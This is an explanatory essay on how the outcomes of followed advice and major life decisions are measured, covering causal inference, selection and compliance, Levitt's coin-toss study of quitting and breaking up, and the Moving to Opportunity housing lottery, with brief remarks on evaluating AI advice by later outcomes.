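# How followed advice and major life decisions turn out: the field evidence, and what it means for judging AI advice

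## How to tell whether advice or a decision turned out well

Researchers study how advice and decisions turn out by following people after they receive advice or make a major choice, such as leaving a job or a partner. They record later outcomes, which may include happiness, health, income or employment, weeks, months or years afterward. Economists, psychologists and medical statisticians have all worked on the problem that a good outcome does not by itself show whether the advice caused it. The same problem applies to AI systems that give personal advice. Developers can easily ask users whether they liked an answer, but it is much harder to do outcome-grounded evaluation, which means judging advice by its measured effect on the later outcomes of the people who received it.

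### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a friend advises Ana to quit her job, and six months after quitting she is happier. This doesn't show that the advice was good, because we don't know how happy she would have been if she had stayed. Her difficult manager might have left in March, or her mood might have improved anyway after a bad winter. If she would have been even happier in the old job, the advice was bad, even though her life is now going well. Similarly, if she had quit and been miserable, the advice could still have been good, since staying might have been worse.

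*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) sets out a model in which each person u has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u) under the treatment (here, quitting) and Y_c(u) under the alternative (staying). The effect of quitting on Ana is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The definition also makes every effect relative to some alternative, so quitting may have one effect compared with staying put and a different one compared with staying and asking for a transfer.

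Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume stability. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Ana makes the same assumption when she compares her happiness now with her happiness six months ago, but it is much shakier for people, because they tend to think about quitting when things are unusually bad. *A Longitudinal Investigation Into the Relationship Between Working as a Speech and Language Therapist and Wellbeing* (2025) reports a change much like Ana's. The 17 therapists who changed jobs between two rounds of questions rose from 33.1 to 37.9 on a scale of job satisfaction, while the 275 who stayed went from 37.2 to 37.5. The 17 may have found better jobs, or they may have answered the first round during a bad spell that would have passed anyway. We can't tell which from these figures, because so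 few people changed jobs and all of them chose to.

Holland's other way around the problem is to estimate the average effect across a group of people instead of the effect on Ana. If some people quit and others stay, the quitters' average outcome minus the stayers' can estimate the average effect of quitting, provided that the two groups were alike to begin with.

### Who changes, and who does as they are told

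People who make a change or follow advice usually differ beforehand from people who do not, which researchers call selection. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) used a coin toss to assign people at random to a change or to the status quo. Levitt found that those who made a change were younger, less educated, poorer and less likely to be married than those who did not. He added that nobody can know in advance which way such differences will bias a comparison of the two groups.

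German data show why the direction of the bias is hard to guess. *The interplay of domain-and life satisfaction in predicting life events* (Kaiser, Hennecke and Luhmann, 2020) used a large annual household survey to predict who would change jobs in the following year. Each extra point of job satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with about 21% lower odds of changing. But among people equally satisfied with their jobs, each extra point of life satisfaction went with about 6.5% higher odds. Kaiser and colleagues interpret this as a sign that leaving a job takes resources. Job changers are therefore less happy at work than other people but, at a given level of job satisfaction, happier in general. A later comparison of changers with stayers mixes both differences with the effects of the new job.

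Selection among people who follow instructions can be just as large. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that began enrolling heart-attack survivors in 1966, gave 2,787 men a placebo. Men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than men who took fewer. The pills contained no active drug, so the gap almost certainly came from differences between the men. Murray and Hernán first used statistical adjustment to reduce the gap to 2.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Their reanalysis, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), confirmed that adjustment removes most of the gap. But they needed 39 characteristics measured at the start, and updates on most of them every four months for five years. Comparing people who took a career adviser's advice with people who ignored it would require comparable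 data.

An employer can easily make the same mistake. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) randomly assigned eligibility for a wellness programme among nearly 5,000 employees. More than 56% of the eligible employees took part (Jones et al., 2018, an early version of the study). In the year before the programme began, those who later joined already had lower medical spending and healthier habits than those who did not. A manager who compared these two groups afterwards would have concluded that the programme saved money. When Jones and colleagues instead compared employees who were randomly assigned eligibility with those who were not, they found no significant effect on total medical spending.

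### The people whom advice can move

Even a randomized study has to choose the right people to study. Levitt imagined taking 1,000 married couples from the general population and forcing 500 of them to divorce. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable, but the result would be nearly useless, because most of the couples would never have considered divorce and their misery would dominate the result. Someone considering divorce wants to know how it turns out for others who are considering it.

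That person is the marginal decision-maker, someone so close to undecided that a small push can change the choice. Advice changes only these people's choices. Someone who will quit whatever a friend recommends may enjoy the conversation or learn from it, but will still quit.

People on the margin are undecided because their options look about equally good. If they have weighed those options correctly, economic theory predicts that they will do equally well on average whichever they choose. A large gap in either direction would suggest that they misjudge one of the options. It could also mean that they care about something the researcher did not measure. For example, a father may stay in a dull marriage for his children's sake, even though he knows he would be happier if he left.

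Which people are marginal also depends on what pushes them to change. A coin toss moves people who are close to indifferent or glad to let something else decide, while a trusted doctor or a persuasive chatbot may also move people who had good reasons not to change. An estimate based on people moved by one kind of push may therefore not hold for people moved by another.

### From an instruction to the effect of a decision

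An invented example shows how researchers use random instructions to estimate the effect of a decision. Two hundred people are wondering whether to make a change. An experimenter picks 100 of them at random and tells them to change, and 60 do. She tells the other 100 not to change, but 40 do anyway. Six months later, average happiness on a ten-point scale is 6.2 among the people told to change and 6.0 among those told not to.

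Compliance is the extent to which people follow an instruction from a coin toss, an adviser or an experimenter. In both groups 60 of 100 people complied, but many of them would have done the same thing without any instruction. The instruction raised the share who changed from 40% to 60%.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied: 6.2 − 6.0 = 0.2. It is the effect of being *told* to change. To get at the effect of changing, researchers divide it by the difference in behaviour that the instruction caused, and the result is the instrumental-variable estimate:

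(6.2 − 6.0) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.0

The division is easier to understand with totals. For every 100 people in each group, happiness scores add up to 620 among those told to change and 600 among those told to stay. If the instruction changed the decisions of only 20 people in each hundred, those 20 must account for the whole 20-point difference, an average of one point each.

The figures below fill in the example with average happiness scores for people whom no experimenter could identify individually. They reproduce the 6.2 and the 6.0.

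| In each 100 people | Told to change | Told to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 who change whatever they hear | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 who do as they are told | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 40 who stay whatever they hear | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Everyone | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Now suppose someone ignores the random assignment and compares everyone who changed with everyone who stayed. The changers average 5.4 and the stayers 6.8. Changing appears to lower scores by 1.4 points, although it raised them by a full point for every person whose decision was actually open. The unhappy people who were always going to leave lower the changers' average.

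Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that the ratio gives the average effect for the people whose decision the assignment changes, under conditions that no one can fully test. The most important condition, which random assignment does not guarantee, is that the instruction affects happiness only through the decision. Suppose the 40 people who stay whatever they hear feel guilty about ignoring the instruction to change, and each loses a quarter of a point. The average for everyone told to change falls from 6.2 to 6.1, and the estimate drops from 1.0 to 0.5, even though changing has the same effect on happiness as before. Damon Jones, one of the researchers on the wellness trial, argued in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that this condition is likely to fail in some common settings because the assignment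 directly affects people whose choice it does not alter.

The assumption that advice affects outcomes only through the decision is harder to defend for real advice than for a bare instruction. A good adviser listens, gives reasons, and may mention a job vacancy or a lawyer, all of which can make someone happier or better off without changing the decision. Estimating the intention-to-treat effect doesn't require this assumption, because that effect includes everything the advice did, through the decision or otherwise.

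Imbens and Angrist's other condition is that the instruction leads nobody to do the opposite. This can fail because some people resent being told what to do. If 30 in every 100 people obey and gain one point from changing, while 10 do the opposite of what they are told and gain three points from changing, the gains cancel and the estimate is zero, even though changing would be good for all 40.

A weakness of the intention-to-treat effect is that it can be close to zero simply because few people did as they were told. In the Coronary Drug Project, five-year mortality was 20.0% among men assigned to the drug clofibrate and 20.9% among men assigned to placebo. About a third of the men in each group had taken less than 80% of their pills. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, the investigators therefore wondered whether the overall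 result hid a benefit for those who took the drug properly. Career advice that nobody follows would likewise show no effect and be useless as advice, though the course of action it recommended might be excellent.

Noise also makes the estimate imprecise. In the German survey, life satisfaction averaged 6.93 with a standard deviation of 1.75. If happiness in the invented example varied as much, a gap of 0.2 between two groups of 100 would be smaller than its standard error of about 0.25, and the estimate of 1.0 would have a standard error of more than a point. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 1,200 people in each group. If the instruction moved only 10% of people rather than 20%, she would need about four times as many.

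### What to measure

All of this arithmetic takes some measure of success as given, and studies of advice use four quite different ones.

An immediate rating is the advisee's judgement of advice when they receive it, before acting on it. These ratings are easy to collect and nearly everyone can give one, but they can't reflect what happens afterwards, and people are not especially good at predicting whether advice will help. *Tips From the Top*, by Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, reports a series of studies in which 8,693 adults played a game after getting tips from earlier players. Tips from the best players helped no more than tips from anyone else. Recipients didn't know how well their advisers had played, yet they believed the best players' tips had helped them more. The best players had given more advice, and recipients apparently took the amount as a sign of quality. People judging advice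 about a marriage have even less evidence to go by, because feedback comes more slowly than in a game.

Later well-being means the happiness or life satisfaction people report weeks or months later. The results can depend heavily on when people are surveyed. In *Dissolution of Non-cohabiting Relationships and Changes in Life Satisfaction and Mental Health*, life satisfaction fell for both men and women after a break-up. A year later, the women had recovered, but the men were still below their earlier level. Surveying the women immediately would therefore make break-ups look worse for them than surveying them a year later, and neither survey would show how they would have felt had they stayed. This measure also leaves out how the decision affected other people, such as the children or the partner who was left. And people whose choice went badly may be too embarrassed to return the survey.

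Retrospective endorsement is a person's later statement that a decision was right or that they would make it again. It is only weakly related to happiness. Two months after the coin toss, Levitt found a correlation of 0.177 between people's happiness and their belief that they had made the correct decision, and of 0.104 between their happiness and saying that with perfect foresight they would choose the same again. The two endorsement questions correlated at only 0.278 with each other. The correlations with happiness were low partly because many of the decisions were small, like dyeing one's hair, and would not be expected to affect overall happiness. They were somewhat higher for the important decisions. People also have a motive to defend a choice for which they gave up a lot. Someone who has ended a long relationship may find it hard to admit that it was a mistake, and she, like a researcher,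 cannot observe what would have happened had she stayed. People may also reasonably call a decision correct even though it turned out badly, because it was right given what they knew at the time.

External results are outcomes such as earnings, employment, medical spending or survival, which a researcher can often take from records without relying on anyone's mood or memory. But they may not measure what the person wanted. A lawyer who leaves her firm to teach would count as a failure by earnings, even if she prefers teaching. Kaiser and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people with high incomes were not the ones who reported the greatest satisfaction with their lives. The conclusion also depends on which record the researcher picks. The Illinois wellness programme durably raised the share of employees who went for health screening, but made no detectable difference to total medical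 spending.

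## The coin-toss experiment on quitting, breaking up and other life decisions

In January 2013 Steven Levitt, a University of Chicago economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened a website, FreakonomicsExperiments.com, where people stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin to settle it. He needed thousands of people who were undecided about something serious and a random push strong enough to change what some of them did, and the two are hard to find together. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the results in 2021.

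Using a coin as the adviser is helpful for evaluating advice because its recommendation contains no information about the person who receives it. If people who got heads later fared better than people who got tails, it can't be because a wise adviser matched the recommendation to the person.

### Recruiting people who could not decide

Levitt advertised the site through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, the economics blog Marginal Revolution, and articles in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*. About 165,000 people visited in roughly a year, and they tossed the coin about 23,500 times. He dropped tosses with technical problems, mostly faulty email addresses, which left 22,511.

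A visitor picked a question from a menu, such as "Should I quit my job?", or wrote her own. She answered a short survey about herself, her current happiness and how likely she was to make the change, from 0% to 100%. She could also name a friend or relative for Levitt to contact later as a witness, and about 30% of people did. When she tossed the coin, heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant putting it off for at least two months. (In a few cases the sides were reversed, but Levitt calls every instruction to change "heads".) The site stressed that following the coin mattered to the study, but didn't explain the study's purpose.

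Each visitor also saw a randomly chosen fact about her decision. Which fact people saw made no statistically significant difference to what they did, whereas the coin made a large one. But the two facts about quitting a job are a poor test of whether information influences people less than a bare instruction does, because both favour quitting. One was that job openings had risen by nearly 70% since 2009, and the other was that unemployed people were more often happy than people who disliked their jobs. Even if both facts had persuaded people to quit, comparing them would not have revealed that effect. A proper test needs a group that sees no fact, or facts that point in opposite directions.

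Levitt separated big decisions from small ones by having outsiders rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. He put the cut-off in the gap between moving (3.45) and going on a diet (3.0). The ten questions above it counted as important and drew 8,026 tosses. The most popular were quitting a job (2,186 tosses), breaking up (1,686) and going back to school (1,203). The less important questions included splurging, getting a tattoo and dyeing one's hair. Levitt concedes that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but reports that the main findings hold when he uses the ratings themselves instead of two groups. His happiness estimates leave out questions that have no status quo, such as which college to attend.

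Two months and six months after the toss, he emailed people a survey about whether they had made the change and how happy they were. The survey reminded them of their question but not of how the coin had landed. He received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. Not all of the drop is nonresponse, because the study ended before 3,655 people were due to receive the second survey. The witnesses answered parallel questions about what the person had done and how happy the person seemed.

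The published article describes the main happiness question as a seven-point scale in some places and a ten-point scale in another. It must have been a ten-point scale, because the average answer at six months was 7.06, above the maximum on a seven-point scale. Levitt's 2016 working paper also gives the range as 1 to 10.

### How many people obeyed the coin

At two months, 63% of people's actions matched the coin toss, compared with the roughly half that would have matched if the coin had no influence. About half of the people who got heads had made the change, compared with a quarter of those who got tails. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, heads raised the rate of change by 24.9 percentage points. By six months the difference had fallen to 21.1 points, which Levitt takes as a sign that the coin partly sped up changes that would have happened anyway.

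Compliance was much lower on the important questions. Getting heads raised the share of people who made the change by 11.1 percentage points at two months and 11.2 at six months, compared with 36.4 and 29.5 on the less important questions. So for jobs and relationships, the experiment can measure the effects of changing only for the roughly 11 people in every 100 whose decision depended on the coin.

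Levitt's simplest explanation for why anyone would quit a job because of a coin toss is that many visitors really were close to indifferent, so a slight wish to help with research was enough to sway them. He also suggests that people may regret a bad outcome less if they gave up control of the decision. The coin affected even people who claimed to have decided. Among those who said they were 100% likely to make a change, only about 80% of those who got heads had made it two months later, compared with fewer than half of those who got tails.

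Levitt sees signs of status quo bias, a preference for the present arrangement beyond its merits, in how people's forecasts compared with what they did. On average, people gave themselves a 42% chance of changing. Somewhat fewer had changed at two months, and about half had by six months. This is weak evidence of bias. The six-month figure can't show that people eventually lived up to their forecasts, which covered only the first two months. The shortfall was largest among people who were certain they would change, but someone who predicts 100% can only be wrong by overestimating. The changes in people's happiness are stronger evidence of status quo bias.

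### Happiness at two months and at six

Six months after tossing the coin on an important question, people who had made the change were 1.01 points happier than people who had not. That comparison is subject to selection bias because people chose whether to follow the coin. Comparing people who tossed heads with people who tossed tails avoids this bias and gives an instrumental-variable estimate of 2.15 points (standard error 0.65, 95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 3.4).

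People who got heads were 11.2 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails. Multiplying 0.112 by the estimated effect of 2.15 points gives about 0.24, so people who got heads were on average about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. If that whole difference came from the 11 in every 100 people whose behaviour the coin changed, they gained a little over two points each.

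The 0.24 is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the figure that would matter to someone evaluating an adviser. If one adviser told everybody to change and another told everybody to wait, the first adviser's clients would end up 0.24 points happier on average than the second's. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for any client to notice in her own life, although the estimated effect is very large for the few people whose decision the advice changed.

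| Questions and survey | Extra change after heads, in percentage points | Estimated effect of changing on happiness (standard error) | Implied gap between heads and tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important, two months | 11.1 | 0.55 (0.50) | 0.06 |
| Important, six months | 11.2 | 2.15 (0.65) | 0.24 |
| Less important, two months | 36.4 | −0.07 (0.12) | −0.03 |
| Less important, six months | 29.5 | −0.08 (0.19) | −0.02 |

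At two months, the estimate for important questions was imprecise, compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 1.5 points. The benefits may plausibly have taken time to appear, since leaving a job or a partner is disruptive at first, but the figures barely establish this. The six-month estimate is 1.6 points higher, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 if we treat the two estimates as independent. The estimates also come from different sets of people, with 4,607 respondents at two months and only 2,874 at six.

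Changes on the less important questions had no detectable effect on happiness, although the coin changed far more people's behaviour on these than on the important ones. The lack of an effect after six months is unsurprising for choices such as whether to dye one's hair. For changes that can fail, Levitt asked only whether people had tried. Witnesses reported that only 21% of people who tried to break a bad habit had succeeded at two months, and 24% at six.

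The timing of the survey can reverse which advice looks good. Going on a diet raised happiness by 0.75 points at two months (standard error 0.25), but by only 0.15 at six months (standard error 0.36). At two months, an evaluator would have favoured advice to diet and seen little benefit in advice to quit or break up, but at six months she would have concluded the opposite. The diet result is one of many that Levitt reports and could easily be due to chance, but an AI developer who follows up with users only once would face the same problem.

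### Quitting, breaking up and the decisions nobody can judge

The headline result combines ten very different decisions. Separately, at six months, the main ones look like this, with standard errors in brackets:

| Decision | Extra change after heads, in percentage points | Estimated effect of changing on happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Quit a job | 7.0 (3.1) | 5.2 (2.3) |
| Break up | 15.7 (4.0) | 2.7 (1.3) |
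| Go back to school | 13.3 (4.2) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Have a child | 19.3 (7.3) | −0.5 (1.3) |
| Move | 8.7 (5.3) | 3.2 (2.8) |
| Start a business | 7.7 (7.4) | 5.3 (5.7) |
| Quit smoking | 14.7 (7.8) | −1.1 (2.0) |

Only quitting a job and breaking up have statistically significant effects. The estimate for quitting, a rise of 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, is hard to believe if taken literally. Someone would have to start at 4.8 or lower to rise that much, and the average respondent was near 7.

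The estimated effects on happiness come from dividing by a small and uncertain number, so a modest error in that number causes a huge error in the result. The figures for quitting imply that people who got heads were about 0.36 points happier than those who got tails. To find the effect of quitting, we divide 0.36 by the extra share of people who quit because of the coin. Levitt estimates that share at 7 percentage points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13. If it was 13, the effect of quitting is 2.8 points. If it was 3, the effect is 12 points, which is impossible on this scale. The problem is worse for moving. At two months the coin had shifted behaviour by only 0.4 percentage points, and the estimated effect of moving on happiness was 56 points, with a standard error of 451.

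Economists commonly distrust this kind of estimate when the push is less than about three times its standard error. The coin's push was 2.3 times its standard error for quitting and 3.9 times for breaking up, so the estimate for quitting fails this test and the one for breaking up passes. Levitt reports six-month estimates for 20 separate decisions. Two were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. When estimates are this noisy, the significant ones also tend to be too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. Quitting may well have made these people happier, but the 5.2-point estimate is not a reliable measure of how much.

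For having a child, the confidence interval runs from a loss of three points to a gain of two. The intervals for school and moving are about as wide or wider, so the experiment was too small to show whether these decisions make a difference. The estimate for having a child also measures almost nothing of life with a child, because someone who started trying for a baby after the toss would normally be at most pregnant by the six-month survey.

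The combined result is more reliable than any of its parts, since the coin's overall effect on important decisions was more than six times its standard error. But it mostly reflects quitting a job and breaking up, which account for roughly four-fifths of the total when we multiply each implied gap in happiness by the number of people who answered that question. The experiment is therefore better evidence about leaving a job or a partner than about life changes in general.

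### Whether people thought they had chosen well

In the two-month survey, Levitt also asked people to judge their decision in hindsight, including whether it had been correct. He scored a "yes" as 1, a "no" as 0 and any other answer as 0.5. Making a change raised the "correct decision" score by 0.46 on important questions and by 0.29 on less important ones, even though the less important changes had no measurable effect on happiness.

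That second result may mean that dieting or joining a gym did people some good that a question about overall happiness is too general to detect. It may also mean that people who have made an effort like to think it was worthwhile. Levitt's data can't distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator would have credited the coin with good advice about minor decisions if they relied on endorsement, but not if they relied on happiness.

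Endorsement also predicted later happiness poorly. Believing at two months that the decision was correct correlated at only 0.10 with happiness at six months, compared with 0.47 for happiness at two months. One could read this as evidence that people can't tell whether they chose well.

Happiness has many causes besides the decision. A cheerful, healthy person with good friends will probably report high happiness on both surveys, however her coin landed. Happiness on the first survey predicts happiness on the second largely because those causes persist, so the correlation isn't evidence about whether happiness is a good measure of the decision's effect.

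Even if people judged their decisions perfectly, their judgements might correlate only weakly with their happiness. Levitt's figures imply that happiness had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. For a rough calculation, suppose the effects of people's decisions had a standard deviation of half a point and were unrelated to everything else in their lives. If everyone knew exactly how their own decision had affected them, their judgements would correlate with happiness at only 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2. Many of the decisions behind the 0.10 correlation were trivial, which lowers the maximum further.

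Endorsement no longer looks much worse than happiness as a predictor when the question is about change. At six months Levitt asked people whether they were better or worse off than when they tossed the coin, which removes some of the influence of temperament. Their answers correlated only weakly with both two-month measures, at 0.13 for their belief that they had decided correctly and 0.14 for their happiness.

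### Could something else explain the result?

The volunteers were unusual. They tended to be young, male, highly educated and fond of Freakonomics, and they liked the idea of letting a coin settle a major dilemma. Levitt accepts that ordinary people would obey the coin less. It is less clear whether they would also gain less from changing. The volunteers might have had unusually much to gain because they had put off obvious changes for years. Levitt replies that such people should have felt a large benefit by two months, and that the volunteers didn't. His reply is not very convincing, because the two-month estimate is compatible with a gain of 1.5 points and even a long-overdue divorce can be miserable for the first few months.

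A more serious problem is that most people who tossed the coin did not complete the six-month survey. This can bias the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out after heads than after tails. Suppose half of each group are happy and average 9, the other half are unhappy and average 5, and the coin has no effect on anyone. If 70% of everyone with tails responds, their average is 7.0. If 75% of the happy people with heads respond but only 65% of the unhappy ones, the heads average is 7.14. The difference in who responded would then create a gap of 0.14, more than half of Levitt's 0.24.

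Levitt could test for this bias because witnesses told him how happy people were even when those people had stopped answering. On important questions at six months, 77.1% of the happier people responded after heads and 75.2% after tails, compared with 66.3% and 63.0% of the less happy. If anything, this is slightly the opposite of the worrying pattern. But the comparison rests on fewer than 500 people and has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, so a ten-point difference like the one in the example is well within its margin of error. In a footnote, Levitt also reports finding this bias on the less important questions at six months. His check is somewhat reassuring, but it could not have detected a bias large enough to produce half of the result.

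Levitt, again using the witnesses, found that people who followed the coin were also more likely to respond. At six months, 75% of them completed the survey, against 68% of those who had not followed it. He calculates that this difference accounts for about a fifth of the measured compliance on important questions at two months, and 25 to 30% at six months. The coin's true effect may therefore have been nearer 8 percentage points than 11.

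Levitt acknowledges that this could bias the happiness estimate in either direction. The extra respondents add changers to the heads group and stayers to the tails group, so the comparison between heads and tails becomes partly an ordinary comparison between changers and stayers. If these respondents are otherwise typical, the estimate of 2.15 is a blend of the true effect and the ordinary gap of 1.01, and the true effect is larger, perhaps 2.6. But people who care a lot about pleasing an experimenter may not be typical.

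Some people may have lied about obeying the coin. At two months, 61% of participants with a witness said they had followed it on an important question, while witnesses said 57% had. At six months, the figures were 55% and 56%. False claims would exaggerate the coin's influence on decisions. Levitt's calculation of the effect of changing divides by that influence, so his estimate would be too small.

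People might instead have exaggerated their happiness after a difficult change, to themselves as much as to Levitt. But the witnesses also rated those who had changed as happier at six months, by 1.41 points, close to the 1.34-point gap in participants' own ratings. Those who changed may still have convinced their friends as well as themselves that they were happier than they were. Levitt could not usefully repeat the comparison of heads with tails using the witnesses' ratings, because the standard error grew to nearly three points.

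He also says people may have exaggerated their happiness if they had followed the coin, but he reports no test of this. Any such exaggeration probably matters little at six months. Across all questions, roughly 60% of people had followed the coin whether they got heads or tails, so exaggeration would raise the average happiness of both groups by about the same amount.

### Whether the coin changes feelings as well as decisions

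The estimate of 2.15 depends on the assumption that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. Many people have felt suddenly pleased or disappointed when a tossed coin lands. Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019) studied that reaction in *Catalyzing decisions* by having 78 people choose an imaginary five-course meal online, with a coin toss before each choice between two dishes. Half the participants treated the coin as a suggestion, and half were told to ignore it. On a seven-point scale of how strongly they had felt a preference immediately after the tosses, the first group averaged 3.85 and the second 2.10. Yet people did not pick the suggested dish more often than chance.

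In a second experiment, with 87 people, Jaffé and colleagues used a die that gave a suggestion on only some rolls. People reported satisfaction after 23% of the rolls that gave one and 6.5% of those that did not. Dissatisfaction hardly differed. So getting a suggestion can be pleasant in itself, even when it is random and the person ignores it.

These feelings do seem to reflect what people want. In *This outcome feels right!* (Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2021), participants rated 50 art posters and returned a week or more later to choose between pairs they had rated almost equally. In the largest study, with 114 people, those who tossed a coin before choosing liked its result 1.6 points more, on a seven-point scale, when it favoured the poster they had originally preferred. But tossing the coin didn't make them any more likely to choose that poster. In another study, with 63 people, tossing a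 coin didn't make participants more certain of their choices or more satisfied with them. These results support only half of the popular advice to toss a coin and see how you feel about the answer, because the feeling is informative but people who had it chose no better.

Most of these feelings cancel out in Levitt's estimate. Everyone in his experiment received a suggestion, so the pleasure of getting one would raise the heads and tails averages alike. The toss would also please people who secretly wanted its result, whether that was to change (heads) or to stay (tails). To distort the estimate, a reaction would have to be stronger for one result than the other and still affect people's happiness six months later. Jaffé and colleagues measured feelings about dinner and posters within minutes, so their results don't show whether a reaction to a coin toss about a marriage lasts that long.

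Even a small lasting reaction to the coin would greatly inflate the estimated benefit of changing. If getting heads on an important question cheered people up by 0.1 points regardless of what they then did, dividing by 0.112 would turn that into 0.9 points of apparent benefit. But a lasting lift should also be visible at two months, when the gap between heads and tails was only 0.06 points, and perhaps on the less important questions, where there was no gap in favour of heads. The upheaval of changing could have hidden the lift at two months, but only if the two effects were of similar size. Feelings about the coin seem unlikely to explain much of the result.

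*Why do we flip coins?*, a Cognition and Culture blog commentary, interprets Levitt's results as showing that people gain more happiness from a change when it matches the coin toss. Levitt reports no comparison that would show this, and his estimate assumes that it is false. But his own idea about regret is similar. Someone who quits after getting heads can blame the coin instead of herself if the new job is awful. If that comfort lasts, Levitt measured the effect of quitting with a coin to blame, which may be better than quitting on one's own judgement. Advice from a person or an AI may or may not provide similar comfort.

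The coin could also have changed when people acted. For example, two people might both have left their partners eventually, but the one who got heads left in the first month and the one who got tails left in the fifth. At six months Levitt counts both as having changed, but the first has had much longer to recover. Any resulting difference in happiness would be included in the 0.24 without a matching difference in behaviour, which would inflate the estimate. On important questions, the coin's effect on behaviour did not shrink between two and six months, which suggests that such cases were uncommon.

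### Does it follow that undecided people should choose change?

Levitt's participants did better when they made a change, whereas theory predicts that people on the margin would do equally well either way. He concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices, but in the article he calls the results "merely suggestive". He went further in a press release from Oxford University Press, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), where he recommended that anyone who cannot decide should "choose the action that represents a change" and claimed that we would all be better off if we did more quitting.

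The release makes the evidence sound broader than it is. The experiment was designed to compare heads with tails, and that comparison shows a clear benefit only for the important decisions and only at six months. The release describes people who were told to change as happier on virtually every question at both two and six months, but the article reports that result for people who changed compared with people who did not, regardless of how the coin landed.

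The results are also weakest for the people the rule is meant for. In the 2016 working paper, Levitt divided people facing important decisions by how sure they had been before the toss. Among those who were uncertain whether they would change, changing raised happiness at six months by 1.85 points, with a standard error of 1.12, so the effect could be zero. Among those who already leaned one way or the other, it raised happiness by 2.66 points, with a standard error of 0.80. The two estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference, but they don't support the idea that indecision itself is the sign that one should change.

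Income may matter as well. In the same analysis, the estimated gain was 3.12 points (standard error 0.82) for people earning above $50,000 and 0.57 points (standard error 1.12) for people earning less. The gap falls just short of conventional significance and is one of several Levitt examined, but it would make sense if leaving a job or a shared home is easier for people with savings. Job openings were also rising when his participants were deciding whether to quit, and quitting in a recession could turn out worse.

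Levitt's results cover only six months, a short time to judge a divorce or a change of career. He doubts he could follow his participants for longer, because the study's purpose is now public and could influence their answers. He also measured only the happiness of the person who tossed the coin, not that of a partner left behind. So an undecided person might have been right to hesitate if she was worried about someone else or about problems that would only appear later.

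Levitt's rule is therefore too broad. The experiment is a fair reason to lean towards leaving a job or a partner for someone who is undecided, can afford to leave, and has no strong reason to stay that a happiness survey would miss. It isn't a reason to have a child or go back to school, because the estimates for those decisions are compatible with large effects in either direction. An adviser who told every undecided person to change would also be relying on an average, and some of the people included in that average probably ended up worse off.

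## What later happened to people who moved, emigrated, married or sought an abortion

Levitt followed his coin-tossers for only six months, and the coin changed few of their important decisions. Lotteries and legal limits can have a much stronger effect on what people do, and researchers can interview those people for years. When a government has too few housing vouchers or visas and draws names at random, the losers' outcomes show roughly how the winners would have fared had they lost. Simply comparing movers with stayers would again be biased by selection, since Kaiser and colleagues found that Germans who were less satisfied with their housing were more likely to move the following year.

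### Leaving a poor neighbourhood

Between 1994 and 1998 the US housing department ran a lottery called Moving to Opportunity for 4,604 families in public housing in very poor parts of five large cities. Some winners received a voucher towards private rent that they could at first use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Others received an ordinary voucher without that restriction, and the losers received none. About three-quarters of applicants named escaping gangs and drugs as one of their two main reasons for wanting to move.

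Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues interviewed the adults 10 to 15 years later for *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (2012), and about 90% responded. The interviewers did not know which families had won. Only 48% of families with the restricted voucher and 63% of those with the ordinary one had used it to move, so the researchers compared all the winners with all the losers, whether or not the winners had moved.

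People reported whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Winning a voucher raised happiness by 0.098 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.039. Assuming the voucher didn't affect families who never used it, the effect on those who did was nearly twice as large. Winning had no detectable effect on adults' economic self-sufficiency.

Congress had hoped the programme would raise adults' earnings, but it did not. Most families had applied to get away from crime, and the winners ended up in safer neighbourhoods. An evaluator who looked only at pay would have called the advice to take a voucher worthless, even though the voucher gave many families the safety they wanted.

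Mental health improved by 0.070 standard deviations and physical health by 0.063, each with a standard error of about 0.04. Neither gain is significant at the usual 5% level, but neither differs reliably from the gain in happiness.

Ludwig and colleagues also estimated that a fall of 13 percentage points in neighbourhood poverty raised happiness by as much as the gap between families whose incomes differ by $13,000, which is a lot when the losers' average income was $20,000. But over the whole period the winners' neighbourhoods averaged only 8.2 points less poverty than the losers', so the gain from winning was equivalent to an income difference of about $8,000. This conversion relies on the ordinary gap in happiness between richer and poorer families, who may also differ in other ways that affect happiness, so it doesn't show that an $8,000 raise would have made anyone as happy as the voucher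 did.

The main weakness of the experiment is that families who lost the lottery also moved. They moved 2.2 times on average, and winning added only about 0.6 moves. A year after the lottery, the average poverty rate was 50% in the losers' neighbourhoods and 34% in the winners', but the gap shrank as losers found better areas on their own. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of moving sooner, or to a better area, than a family would have without help. The families were also much poorer than most Americans and had volunteered, so other people might gain less.

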